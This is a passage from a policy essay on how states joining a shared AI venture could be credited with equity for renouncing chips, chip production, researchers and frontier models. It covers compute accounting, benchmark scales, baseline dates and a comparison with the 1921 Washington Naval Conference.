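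Chips in transit are also hard to assign to a state. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so these would count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents, over half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. They are on Chinese territory if the agreement counts Hong Kong with the mainland. Their ownership depends on the sales contracts, and nobody is using them. Crediting only installed chips would be the simplest rule to apply, but it would give China a reason to install them quickly.

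### Whether smuggled chips should earn shares

In the two-member example, counting Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share by ownership from 7% to about 10%. The United States could object that it would be giving up equity to compensate China for chips that American law was supposed to keep from it. Other states that had obeyed the export controls might also resent the change.

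On the other hand, a smuggled H100 can train a model as well as a legal one, so China gives up the same capability by surrendering either. The smuggled chips are also not stolen. Chinese buyers paid for them, sometimes one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal in China.

The practical argument for giving credit seems stronger to me than the moral one against it, but it needs stating in terms of incentives. 

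Giving China credit for smuggled chips would give it a reason to declare them. Without credit, it would lose nothing by hiding them, and these are the chips that other members would find hardest to trace. The agreement should credit only chips that inspectors have physically examined, so that members don't have to agree on whether the total number of smuggled chips is 290,000 or 1.6 million. It would also need a cut-off date, because otherwise the rule would reward faster smuggling.

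### What it takes to make an AI chip

Surrendered chips are easy to replace while the factories keep running. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, this one product line adds as much compute in under two months as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 millimetres across. A plant builds many chips on each wafer, but some have defects, and the proportion that work is the yield, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A plant's output of processors is therefore:

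H100-equivalents per year = wafers per year × chips per wafer × yield × H100-equivalents per chip

Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers a month, fits 60 chips on each, and has a yield of 70%. If each chip matches an H100, the plant makes 42,000 H100-equivalents a month, or about 500,000 a year. With a yield of 35%, it would make half as many, so counting wafers alone would overstate what a producer with low yields gives up.

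The processors then need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory that sits beside them, and another plant has to package the parts together. The stage with the least capacity limits the total. If there are enough processors for 500,000 finished chips a year but enough memory for only 300,000, only 300,000 can be finished. Cutting the output of processors by 200,000 would then have no effect on the supply of AI chips, while any cut in memory would reduce it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the reverse calculation, from sales of finished chips to the memory, packaging and wafers they must have used. Comparing the two calculations is a useful check on both.

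Very few companies control these stages. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes the main ones. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, although it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. It also packages the finished chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the wafers.

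China has a separate supply chain for AI chips, but it produces few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would therefore give up little current production by closing its plants. How much it gave up in later years would depend partly on whether South Korean and American companies sold it memory.

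### Why a factory is different from a stock of chips

Unlike an existing stock of chips, a factory produces more chips each year, so the number a state gives up by closing a plant depends on how long it stays closed. If the plant in the example closes for two years, the world will have a million fewer H100-equivalents. If it closes for ten years, the world will have five million fewer.

One reasonable period is the time a chip remains useful for frontier work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If chips last about four years, a plant that makes 500,000 a year can sustain a stock of about 2 million. Closing it permanently is then comparable to giving up 2 million chips and the right to replace them, whatever weight the parties give factories relative to chips. But plants can also switch to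 better designs, so this comparison may understate the loss.

Lithography machines are one step further back in the supply chain. If ASML stopped selling them, TSMC could keep using the machines it already has, as long as it could get parts and servicing. Chip production would stop growing well before it fell much. A Dutch promise to stop exports would therefore have a smaller effect in the first year than a Taiwanese promise to stop making AI chips, although the difference would narrow over time.

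### Closing, capping or redirecting a plant

Closing a plant would seriously harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. TSMC also makes smartphone chips, and makers of high-bandwidth memory also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. AI demand was enough to raise prices in all of these industries in 2025. A state that closed a whole plant might ask for credit for all of the plant's output, but only part of that output is frontier AI capability.

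A cap on AI chips makes more sense. The plant keeps operating, and the state gives up the difference between the number of AI chips it could make and the number the agreement allows. If the example plant could make 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and the cap is 100,000, the state gives up 400,000 a year. Inspectors would need a definition of an AI chip that designers could not easily get around, for instance by selling a similar processor as a graphics chip.

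The owner could then use the spare capacity for something else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, processor and packaging capacity. Much of that capacity could also serve ordinary electronics, although converting specialised memory and packaging lines would take work. Redirecting a plant costs its owner the difference in profit between AI chips and whatever it makes instead, and buyers of phones and cars might gain from lower prices. The state would give up as much AI capability as if the line stood idle, at a much lower cost. Because the renunciation key compensates states for capability rather than cost, they would receive the same number of shares either way, which would encourage them to choose the less wasteful option.

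However, redirection is fairly easy to reverse. A line that switched from AI processors to phone chips could switch back without a new plant, so other members would have to keep watching it.

### States that make chips but hold few

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter much more to the production of AI chips than to their use. Japan is strongest in materials and equipment, including silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings needed for lithography. Most of what these places produce ends up in American data centres, so a formula based on compute alone would give them small shares. Liu and Turobov find a similar omission in national AI strategies, which tend to cover visible things such as language models and investment but leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware.

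Crediting each state with all the production it could stop would count some chips twice. Suppose the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If Taiwan could stop all of that production by withholding processors, and South Korea could stop 8 million by withholding memory, together they would claim 18 million. The parties could instead divide the credit for each chip among the states whose plants contributed to it, but dividing it by value added would favour expensive stages, and dividing it equally would reward a state for a part that others could easily supply.

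It is also unclear who would sign for TSMC's plants or receive the shares, because China claims Taiwan and most governments do not recognise the island as a state. If Beijing claimed the credit for the plants, Taiwan would refuse to cooperate, and the United States probably would too.

China has leverage further up the supply chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from there, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that China dominates critical raw materials, while a group of countries they call the G7+ dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Awarding shares for this sort of leverage would be a mistake, because a state that agrees to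 keep exporting rare earths gives up a threat but can still build as much AI as before. If the parties counted threats as capability, almost any country with a mine or a port could ask for shares.

The chipmaking states would probably keep their plants open and agree to sell AI chips, or the machines and memory needed to make them, only to the venture and to approved users. That would be valuable to the other members because it would stop a state from replacing the chips it had surrendered. But if the venture bought as much as the old customers had, TSMC and its suppliers would lose very little business. Their governments would have given up the freedom to supply a rival project, but it would be hard to justify giving them as many shares as if they had shut the plants down.

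## Measuring researchers and model performance

A state can own many chips and still fail to train a frontier model because nobody there knows how. A formula that counts only hardware leaves out this know-how. Negotiators could measure it by counting researchers or by testing the models they produce. Published figures of both kinds exist, but a country's position can change greatly depending on which figure is used.

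### Counting researchers

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts the AI authors and inventors based in each of 21 countries. Its data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their research, datasets and models. The table below shows six of the countries, with ranks in brackets. The second column is each country's total multiplied by the percentage who hold a PhD.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | With a PhD | Per 100,000 people |
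|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 (1st) | 92,600 (1st) | 64.8 (8th) |
| India | 50,460 (2nd) | 9,300 (5th) | About 3.5 (21st) |
| Germany | 48,520 (3rd) | 12,500 (3rd) | 58.1 (9th) |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 (4th) | 17,600 (2nd) | 49.6 (12th) |
| Canada | 31,450 (5th) | 11,500 (4th) | 76.2 (6th) |
| Switzerland | 9,980 (11th) | 4,400 (9th) | 110.5 (1st) |

If the top five countries divided equity by their total number of researchers, India would get 13%. Counting only those with PhDs would reduce India's share to 6.5% and raise Britain's from 9% to 12%. Figures per head don't belong in the formula, because a large population doesn't make a country's laboratories less capable.

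Even the PhD count is far too broad. Healthcare, computer vision and software engineering are among the most common specialisms, and most people in those fields have never worked on a frontier model. Probably a few thousand people worldwide have, and their employers don't publish lists of them.

A more serious problem is that the Zeki data leave out China. Other figures in the same survey cover it, but they measure what researchers produce, and they give conflicting results. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States about 12%. But American patents account for 52% of citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents for 30%. The United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China released 30. If the two countries divided a venture in proportion to these figures, China would get 86% by patents, 36% by citations and 37.5% by notable models.

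### Workplace, nationality and training

Many researchers work outside the country where they were born or studied, so the parties would also have to decide which country to credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A employs 1,000 frontier researchers. Half are its own nationals, 300 come from State B and 200 come from State C. B employs 500 researchers and C employs 100, all nationals who trained at home. Of the foreign researchers in A, 200 of those from B and 100 of those from C took their doctorates in A, and the rest trained in their home countries.

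| Who gets the credit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of work | 1,000 (63%) | 500 (31%) | 100 (6%) |
| Country of nationality | 500 (31%) | 800 (50%) | 300 (19%) |
| Country of training | 800 (50%) | 600 (37.5%) | 200 (12.5%) |

The United States is roughly in State A's position. Stanford HAI found that more AI authors and inventors moved there than left in every year since 2020, while India had the largest net loss in 2025. A count by nationality would therefore favour India, and presumably China, whose nationals work in American laboratories in large numbers. But the American net gain fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both measured as twelve-month averages.

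Counting researchers by the country where they work best fits an agreement based on what each state gives up. A state that closes a laboratory loses the work of everyone there, regardless of their citizenship. It has no comparable control over its citizens abroad, and it can't give up training it provided in the past.

### What a state can promise about its researchers

Closing a laboratory breaks up its team, takes away their computers and may cut off access to their code. The researchers still remember which methods worked, which ones failed after months of effort, and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Inspectors can watch chips being destroyed, but this knowledge cannot be destroyed in the same way. If the state later breaks the agreement, it can rehire the same people.

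Researchers may also leave. Suppose C receives shares for disbanding its team of 100 researchers, and 60 of them then take jobs in a country outside the agreement. C has given up what it promised, but the other members have given it shares for know-how that has moved to a rival. The venture can reduce this risk by offering the researchers good jobs, but it can't force them to accept.

C also could not lawfully promise that they will stay. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. It allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, so a government could perhaps delay the departure of a few people who know important secrets. Permanently banning thousands of engineers from leaving would be much harder to justify. A companion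 treaty on economic and social rights, which China has ratified and the United States has only signed, protects the right to freely chosen work.

A government can more reasonably make promises about organisations than about individual researchers. It can promise not to fund frontier research, and to prosecute companies that carry it out illegally. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory is open without tracking its former employees.

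AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make headcounts even less informative. Suppose one laboratory has 500 researchers whose agents triple their output, and another has 1,000 researchers and no agents. The first gets 50% more done, but a formula based on headcount would give it half as many shares. Adding agents to the headcount would not fix this, because a laboratory can start or stop thousands of copies in an afternoon. Agents also run on chips, so a formula that already counts chips would credit them twice. A state that disbands its research team but keeps a good research agent still has some of the team's ability.

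### Testing the models

Performance tests avoid some of these difficulties, since the result doesn't depend on whether people or agents built the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model completes correctly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, against American models in April 2026.

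The next table lists three of CAISI's results and two from other sources. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web interfaces in July. *DAYJOB* is a benchmark of professional tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data. The last column shows the share China would receive if it and the United States divided a venture in proportion to these scores.

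| Test | American model | Chinese model | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces (rating) | 1,631 | 1,679 | 51% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Moving software to another programming language | 78% | 44% | 36% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 31% |
| Tax work | 10.8% | 1.6% | 13% |

China's share ranges from 13% to 51% depending on the test. The mathematics test is too easy to separate good models from very good ones, so it gives nearly equal shares. The tax test is so hard that Kimi K3 scores zero, and a country with no better model would receive nothing. Neither result is a good measure of how much capability each country would give up.

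Benchmark scores also leave out cost. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A country with few chips can get more work out of them if its models take little compute to run.

### Combining many tests

An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on the choice of any one. CAISI uses a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model has a capability level θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

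p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty levels that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

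The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) similarly combines scores from many benchmarks, estimates their difficulty statistically and gives more weight to the informative ones. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It refits the whole index as new results arrive, so the score of an unchanged model can change. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models in spring 2026 and 161.7 in a later version of the index. An agreement would therefore need to specify a fixed version of the index.

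### How far China is behind

Analysts often express gaps between models' scores in months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long ago the best American model was no better. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

A later calculation by Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is roughly a comparison between the two countries. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly worse. The lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher.

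The longer figure seems more consistent with the size of the gap, which averaged 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. If that pace halved, the same gap between the same models would become a lag of about fourteen months.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a gap of only two months. The difference may be partly because CAISI included non-public tests, which developers can't easily train for. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Still, it belongs to one of the governments that would be dividing the equity, so China would be unlikely to let it decide how large the gap is.

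The gap may have narrowed in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But its comparison did not include any open-weight model that matched the large jump American models made in April.

The comparison left out Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July without publishing its weights at first. The institute tested it separately with CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Those models also achieved full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

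News coverage often gives the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's survey put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and described the gap as effectively closed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3% by October.

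These percentages don't necessarily conflict with a lag of several months. A model can be eight months behind and still score 97% on a test where the leader scores 100%.

### Why scores are hard to divide

To divide equity in proportion to something, the parties need a scale with a true zero, where zero means there is none of it. H100-equivalents have one, because a state without chips has zero. By contrast, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point at which water freezes.

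Capability scores, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero. The formula above uses only the difference between θ and δ, so adding 100 to the level of every model and every task would not change any predictions. Test results therefore can't show where zero should be. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that the absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

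Suppose State A's best model scores 150 and State B's scores 140. Dividing shares in proportion to the scores gives A 51.7% and B 48.3%. Subtracting 100 from both scores first is equally valid, and gives 55.6% and 44.4%. Subtracting 130 gives 66.7% and 33.3%, which lowers B's share by about 15 percentage points from the original split, though neither model has changed.

Percentage gaps between ratings of this kind have the same problem. The 2.7% lead in Stanford's survey, for example, appears to come from Arena scores, which Rogelberg (2026) describes as a measure of models' relative performance. In the web-interface ranking, Kimi K3's rating was 3% higher than the best American model's. Subtracting 1,600 from both ratings would make Kimi K3's more than twice as high.

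The renunciation key partly solves this problem because it counts the difference between what a state has and what it may keep, and differences between scores are meaningful. If the agreement lets states keep models that score up to 130, A gives up 20 points and B gives up 10, so A gets two-thirds of the shares wherever Epoch AI sets the zero on its scale. However, the shares then depend heavily on the permitted level. If it were 139, A would give up 11 points and B only 1, and A would get 92% of the shares.

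This also assumes that every point is worth the same. Epoch AI designed the index so that equal steps should be equally impressive, but the practical consequences may grow much faster. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If a model that scores 130 can do one-hour tasks, A's model can do 16-hour tasks and B's can do 4-hour tasks. A then gives up 15 hours and B gives up 3, so A's share is 83% instead of 67%.

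Time horizons do have a true zero. The commentator scaling01 favours them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, partly because they are easier to interpret economically. But a state that gives up a model with a 16-hour horizon has not obviously given up four times as much as a state that gives up a model with a 4-hour horizon. It might have given up twice as much, or fifty times as much if the longer horizon lets the model run a research project. The negotiators would again be arguing about the value of the capability, which no test can settle.

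### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The United States might therefore be giving up considerably more than its public scores suggest.

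The United States could seek credit for its unreleased models by letting inspectors test them. UK AISI and CAISI have set some precedent by evaluating closed American models with safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. But a test by a rival's inspectors could reveal what the models can do before the agreement is secure, so a laboratory might reasonably prefer to lose some of the credit. Other countries may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

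Tuning causes the opposite error, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Secret tests help until the questions leak, and some probably will if the tester uses the same ones every year.

### Capability that comes from a rival

A developer can also improve a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models for distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people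 familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A high score for a distilled model may overstate the independent programme that China would be giving up. If American laboratories closed, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data as well as a competitor, and their next models might improve more slowly. There is still a case for full credit, because a distilled model can do the tasks it passes.

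Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its current models would keep their scores, but it would take longer to produce better ones.

### Models that nobody can take back

A state can't give up an open-weight model that its companies have already released. UK AISI points out that people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems where nobody can monitor it. The state may stop hosting the model, but that removes very little capability from the world.

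If the agreement treated the best open-weight model as something every state keeps, the United States would get the entire venture, based on Epoch AI's data for spring 2026. The best open-weight model in that data was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The United States would therefore be giving up about 8 points, while China would be giving up nothing because no Chinese model in the data scored higher than Kimi K2.6.

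A score for a finished model can't sensibly measure what China would sacrifice, because Moonshot and its competitors would be giving up the models they could have built next. China could also promise to stop releasing the weights of future models, which would be valuable even though it would surrender nothing that already exists.

### Using performance and talent without dividing by them

Performance scores are more useful for deciding which states may claim renunciation shares at all. A threshold requires only a ranking or an approximate lag, so the position of zero doesn't matter. The agreement might accept claims only from states whose companies have trained a model within 12 months of the frontier. China would qualify under every 2026 estimate above that gives a lag in months. With a six-month threshold, it would qualify under Epoch AI's figures but not under CAISI's, so negotiators would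 do better to avoid a threshold that close to a serious claimant's estimated lag.

The state would also have to show that its companies trained the model themselves. Otherwise any government could download Kimi K3, rename it and ask for equity. Inspectors could ask for the training records and the location of the chips. For a heavily distilled model, the parties might require evidence that the developer could have reached the threshold without a rival's outputs, though that would be difficult to prove.

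Scores can also help check declarations of computing power. If a state declares 50,000 H100-equivalents but its companies release a model that probably needed several times as many, the state may have hidden or rented chips. The companies may instead have found a more efficient method or relied on distillation, so the score would justify an inspection but would not prove cheating.

Headcounts are less suitable for a threshold, because a country can have thousands of AI researchers and no frontier laboratory. They are mainly useful for planning the closure, since the venture needs to know how many people will lose their jobs, what they can do and how many it can afford to hire. Closing the laboratories, like stopping research, can be a condition of holding shares. If the parties still want to compensate states for know-how, they could measure it by the cost of building a comparable laboratory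 from scratch, which would at least be in dollars, a unit with a true zero.

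## Setting the baseline

Even if the parties agree on how to count chips, they could still disagree about when to count them. The date sets each state's baseline, and AI programmes grow so fast that moving it by a year can greatly change each state's share of the venture. A state that is catching up will want a late date, while a state with a shrinking lead will want an early one.

### Four possible baselines

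The simplest baseline is a past date. No state can change what it held then, but the records may be poor, and a state that started late gets little credit. The parties could instead average several years, which reduces the effect of one unusual year. Or they could count what each state has on the day it signs, which comes closest to what it will shut down.

The fourth baseline is the capability level each state would have reached without the agreement. This fits the ordinary meaning of giving something up, since a state that stops building loses its future programme as well as its present one. But nobody can observe that level, so the parties would have to forecast it.

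Suppose State A has 70 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while State B has 10 units and quadruples its stock every year. The agreement requires both states to give up all their compute.

| Baseline | A's units | B's units | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 17.5 | 0.6 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Average of today and the same date in the last two years | 40.8 | 4.4 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
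| Signing today | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Forecast for two years from now | 280 | 160 | 63.6% | 36.4% |

B would get more than ten times as much under the last baseline as under the first. The size of this effect depends on the two growth rates:

B's units / A's units after *t* years = (10 / 70) × (4 / 2)^*t*

The ratio doubles every year, so B would overtake A after about 2.8 years. If both states grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same and the date would not affect their shares.

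That changes if each state may keep a fixed amount. Suppose A's and B's programmes both double every year and each state may keep 5 units. Today A would give up 65 units and B would give up 5, so A would get 92.9% of the venture. A year later they would give up 135 and 15, and A would get 90%. The allowance matters less as programmes grow, so a late baseline date helps the smaller holder even when it isn't catching up.

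### How fast AI compute grows

The growth rates in the example are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's was growing around fourfold a year. It also reports that the compute chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Growth rates also vary by owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. A late baseline would therefore have favoured countries with large AI companies over those that relied on government and university machines.

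A stock of chips that triples in a year grows by nearly 10% a month, so even "capability on signing" is too vague, because inspectors would need time to find the chips. If they counted one state's chips at signing and an identical state's six months later, the second state would have 73% more and would get 63% of the shares divided between them. The agreement would need to set a single date for every state, and states would have to keep records that let inspectors work out what each state had on that date.

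Real figures for the United States and China show how much the date can matter. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the capacity of known AI clusters in quintillions of operations per second. The last column of this table shows China's share if the two countries divided a venture in proportion to those totals.

| July | China | United States | China's share |
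|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26 | 22 | 55% |
| 2022 | 31 | 66 | 32% |
| 2023 | 49 | 121 | 29% |
| 2024 | 216 | 369 | 37% |
| 2025 | 359 | 1,401 | 20% |

The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figures are a lower bound, so some of these swings may come from which clusters researchers happened to find. Still, in these data China was catching up in the year to July 2024 and falling behind in the year after. If that pattern is real, neither government could be sure in advance which date would suit it, which might make a date in the near future easier to agree on. Export controls probably account for some of China's fall, and whether that makes a late baseline unjust is a separate dispute.

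Averaging doesn't settle the matter either, because it can be done in two ways. If the parties average each country's capacity over the five dates, China gets 26%, since the large figures for 2025 dominate the total. If they average China's percentages instead, it gets 34%. The second method weights each year equally, which is presumably what most people want from an average, but it also means that a tiny stock in 2021 counts as much as one many times larger in 2025.

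### Data centres that do not exist yet

Counting planned capacity can produce strange results. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by total AI computing power, with the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million and China at 400,000. If those three countries divided a venture in proportion to these figures, the Emirates would get 37% and China 0.6%.

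These figures can't describe machines that existed in 2025. The ranking's ten countries have a combined total of about 79 million H100-equivalents. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at a little over 15 million, in data published on 8 January 2026. Even the higher estimate of about 22 million for the end of 2025 is less than the ranking's combined total for the Emirates and China.

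TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, which includes planned ones and labels them as such. The list has two planned sites in Abu Dhabi: a campus of 20 million H100-equivalents expected in 2030, and a phase of OpenAI's Stargate project with 2.5 million expected in 2029. Together they make up 22.5 million of the Emirates' 23.1 million. South Korea's total of 5.1 million matches a single planned data centre.

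The American total has the same problem. About half of it matches a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as "Unlikely". Another reason for doubt is that the ranking's text gives the Emirates just over 188,000 AI chips, each of which would have to be as powerful as about 120 H100s.

The two Abu Dhabi entries probably overlap as well. Epoch AI describes the Stargate site in its notes as part of the larger campus, which is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, so adding the two appears to count the first gigawatt twice. Epoch AI also lists American companies among the campus's expected users, so the Emirates might not be the only state to claim the campus.

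Epoch AI calls its computing estimate for the campus very rough because it is based on the power supply and the completion date. The estimate assumes about 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. OpenAI had a little over 900,000 per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and at that ratio the finished campus would hold about 4.6 million. The other 15 million or so in the estimate depend on more efficient chips that the campus's owners had not yet bought.

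Researchers who work with this data usually avoid the error. Pilz and colleagues based their growth estimates on 389 systems they were confident were already operating, while TRG Datacenters analysed 746 clusters. An agreement could likewise give credit only for chips that were installed and running on the baseline date.

A state that cancels a data centre next month gives something up, which is a reason to count some planned capacity. But counting plans would change the shares greatly. In the Federal Reserve's figures for July 2025, the United States has 83% of existing capacity outside China, the European Union 5% and the rest of the world 12%. Adding the projects planned up to 2030 reduces the American share to 54% and raises the rest of the world's to 43%. The Federal Reserve omits China from the planned figures because too little is known about its projects. Counting plans would therefore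 penalise a government that keeps them secret, and it would give every government a reason to announce more of them.

### Half-built battleships at Washington

Naval powers argued about unfinished capability a century ago. At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that it, Britain and Japan scrap many of their battleships and battlecruisers and build no more for at least ten years. The countries would not receive shares, but each country's baseline determined how large a fleet it could keep, so each had a reason to want a high one.

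In his opening speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed measuring naval strength by the tonnage of existing capital ships, including the work already done on unfinished ones. According to the Press Association's *Size of Fleets*, a half-finished ship would count as half a ship of its size. This rule is more careful than counting every planned ship or none.

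Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as America's because its planners thought it needed one that size to win a war in the western Pacific. A telegram published by the U.S. State Department argued that Japan's existing strength, including unfinished ships, was closer to 50% of America's, and that the American offer of 60% was already generous. The telegram also rejected "national needs" as a basis for a higher ratio, because accepting them would lead back to competitive building. Governments in an AI venture would also be tempted to cite their needs, since each can explain why it needs more computing power than it has.

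If the three countries had instead divided a company by the tonnage each gave up under Hughes's proposal, the largest owner would have depended on how they counted unfinished ships.

| Ships that count | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, with unfinished ships at full tonnage | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Older ships only | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Older ships and the *Mutsu* | 27% | 49% | 23% |

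The first row favours the United States because it had fifteen new ships under construction. That row also counts two Japanese ships for which the builders had only assembled material. The second row favours Britain because it had a large fleet of older ships. Hughes's total for Britain included some ships that Britain had already scrapped.

Hughes's list of ships to scrap included the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship. The list described it as launched, meaning the hull was in the water but the ship might not be ready for service. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a historical essay from Naval Gazing, dates the commissioning to a few weeks before the conference. It adds that donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of the ship, so scrapping it would have been deeply unpopular.

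Japan kept the *Mutsu* after a disagreement about whether it was finished, but the United States and Britain then wanted modern ships too. The conference therefore let the United States finish two battleships that were about 90% complete and scrap two older ones in exchange, as the Press Association's *Smaller Navies* reported. Britain could build two new ships and, once they were ready, scrap four older ones. According to Hansard (1922), the British government later told Parliament that it had no alternative if it was to maintain the agreed ratios.

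The naval powers kept the ratio itself. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, reports long-term limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, exactly 60% of the limit for each of the other two. The powers had room to trade because they were negotiating over particular ships as well as a formula. Similarly, if a state in the AI venture finished a large data centre just before the baseline date, the members could let it keep the site as part of its allowance in return for closing older ones.

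Crediting construction by percentage makes more sense for ships than for data centres. A battleship that is 60% complete already contains much of its steel and machinery. A data centre at the same stage may have walls and a power connection but no chips, and its owner could still use it for ordinary computing. The parties could leave such a site out of the share calculation and pay cash towards what the owner has already spent. That could be expensive, since the fifteen unfinished American ships had already cost $332 million, a very large sum in 1922.

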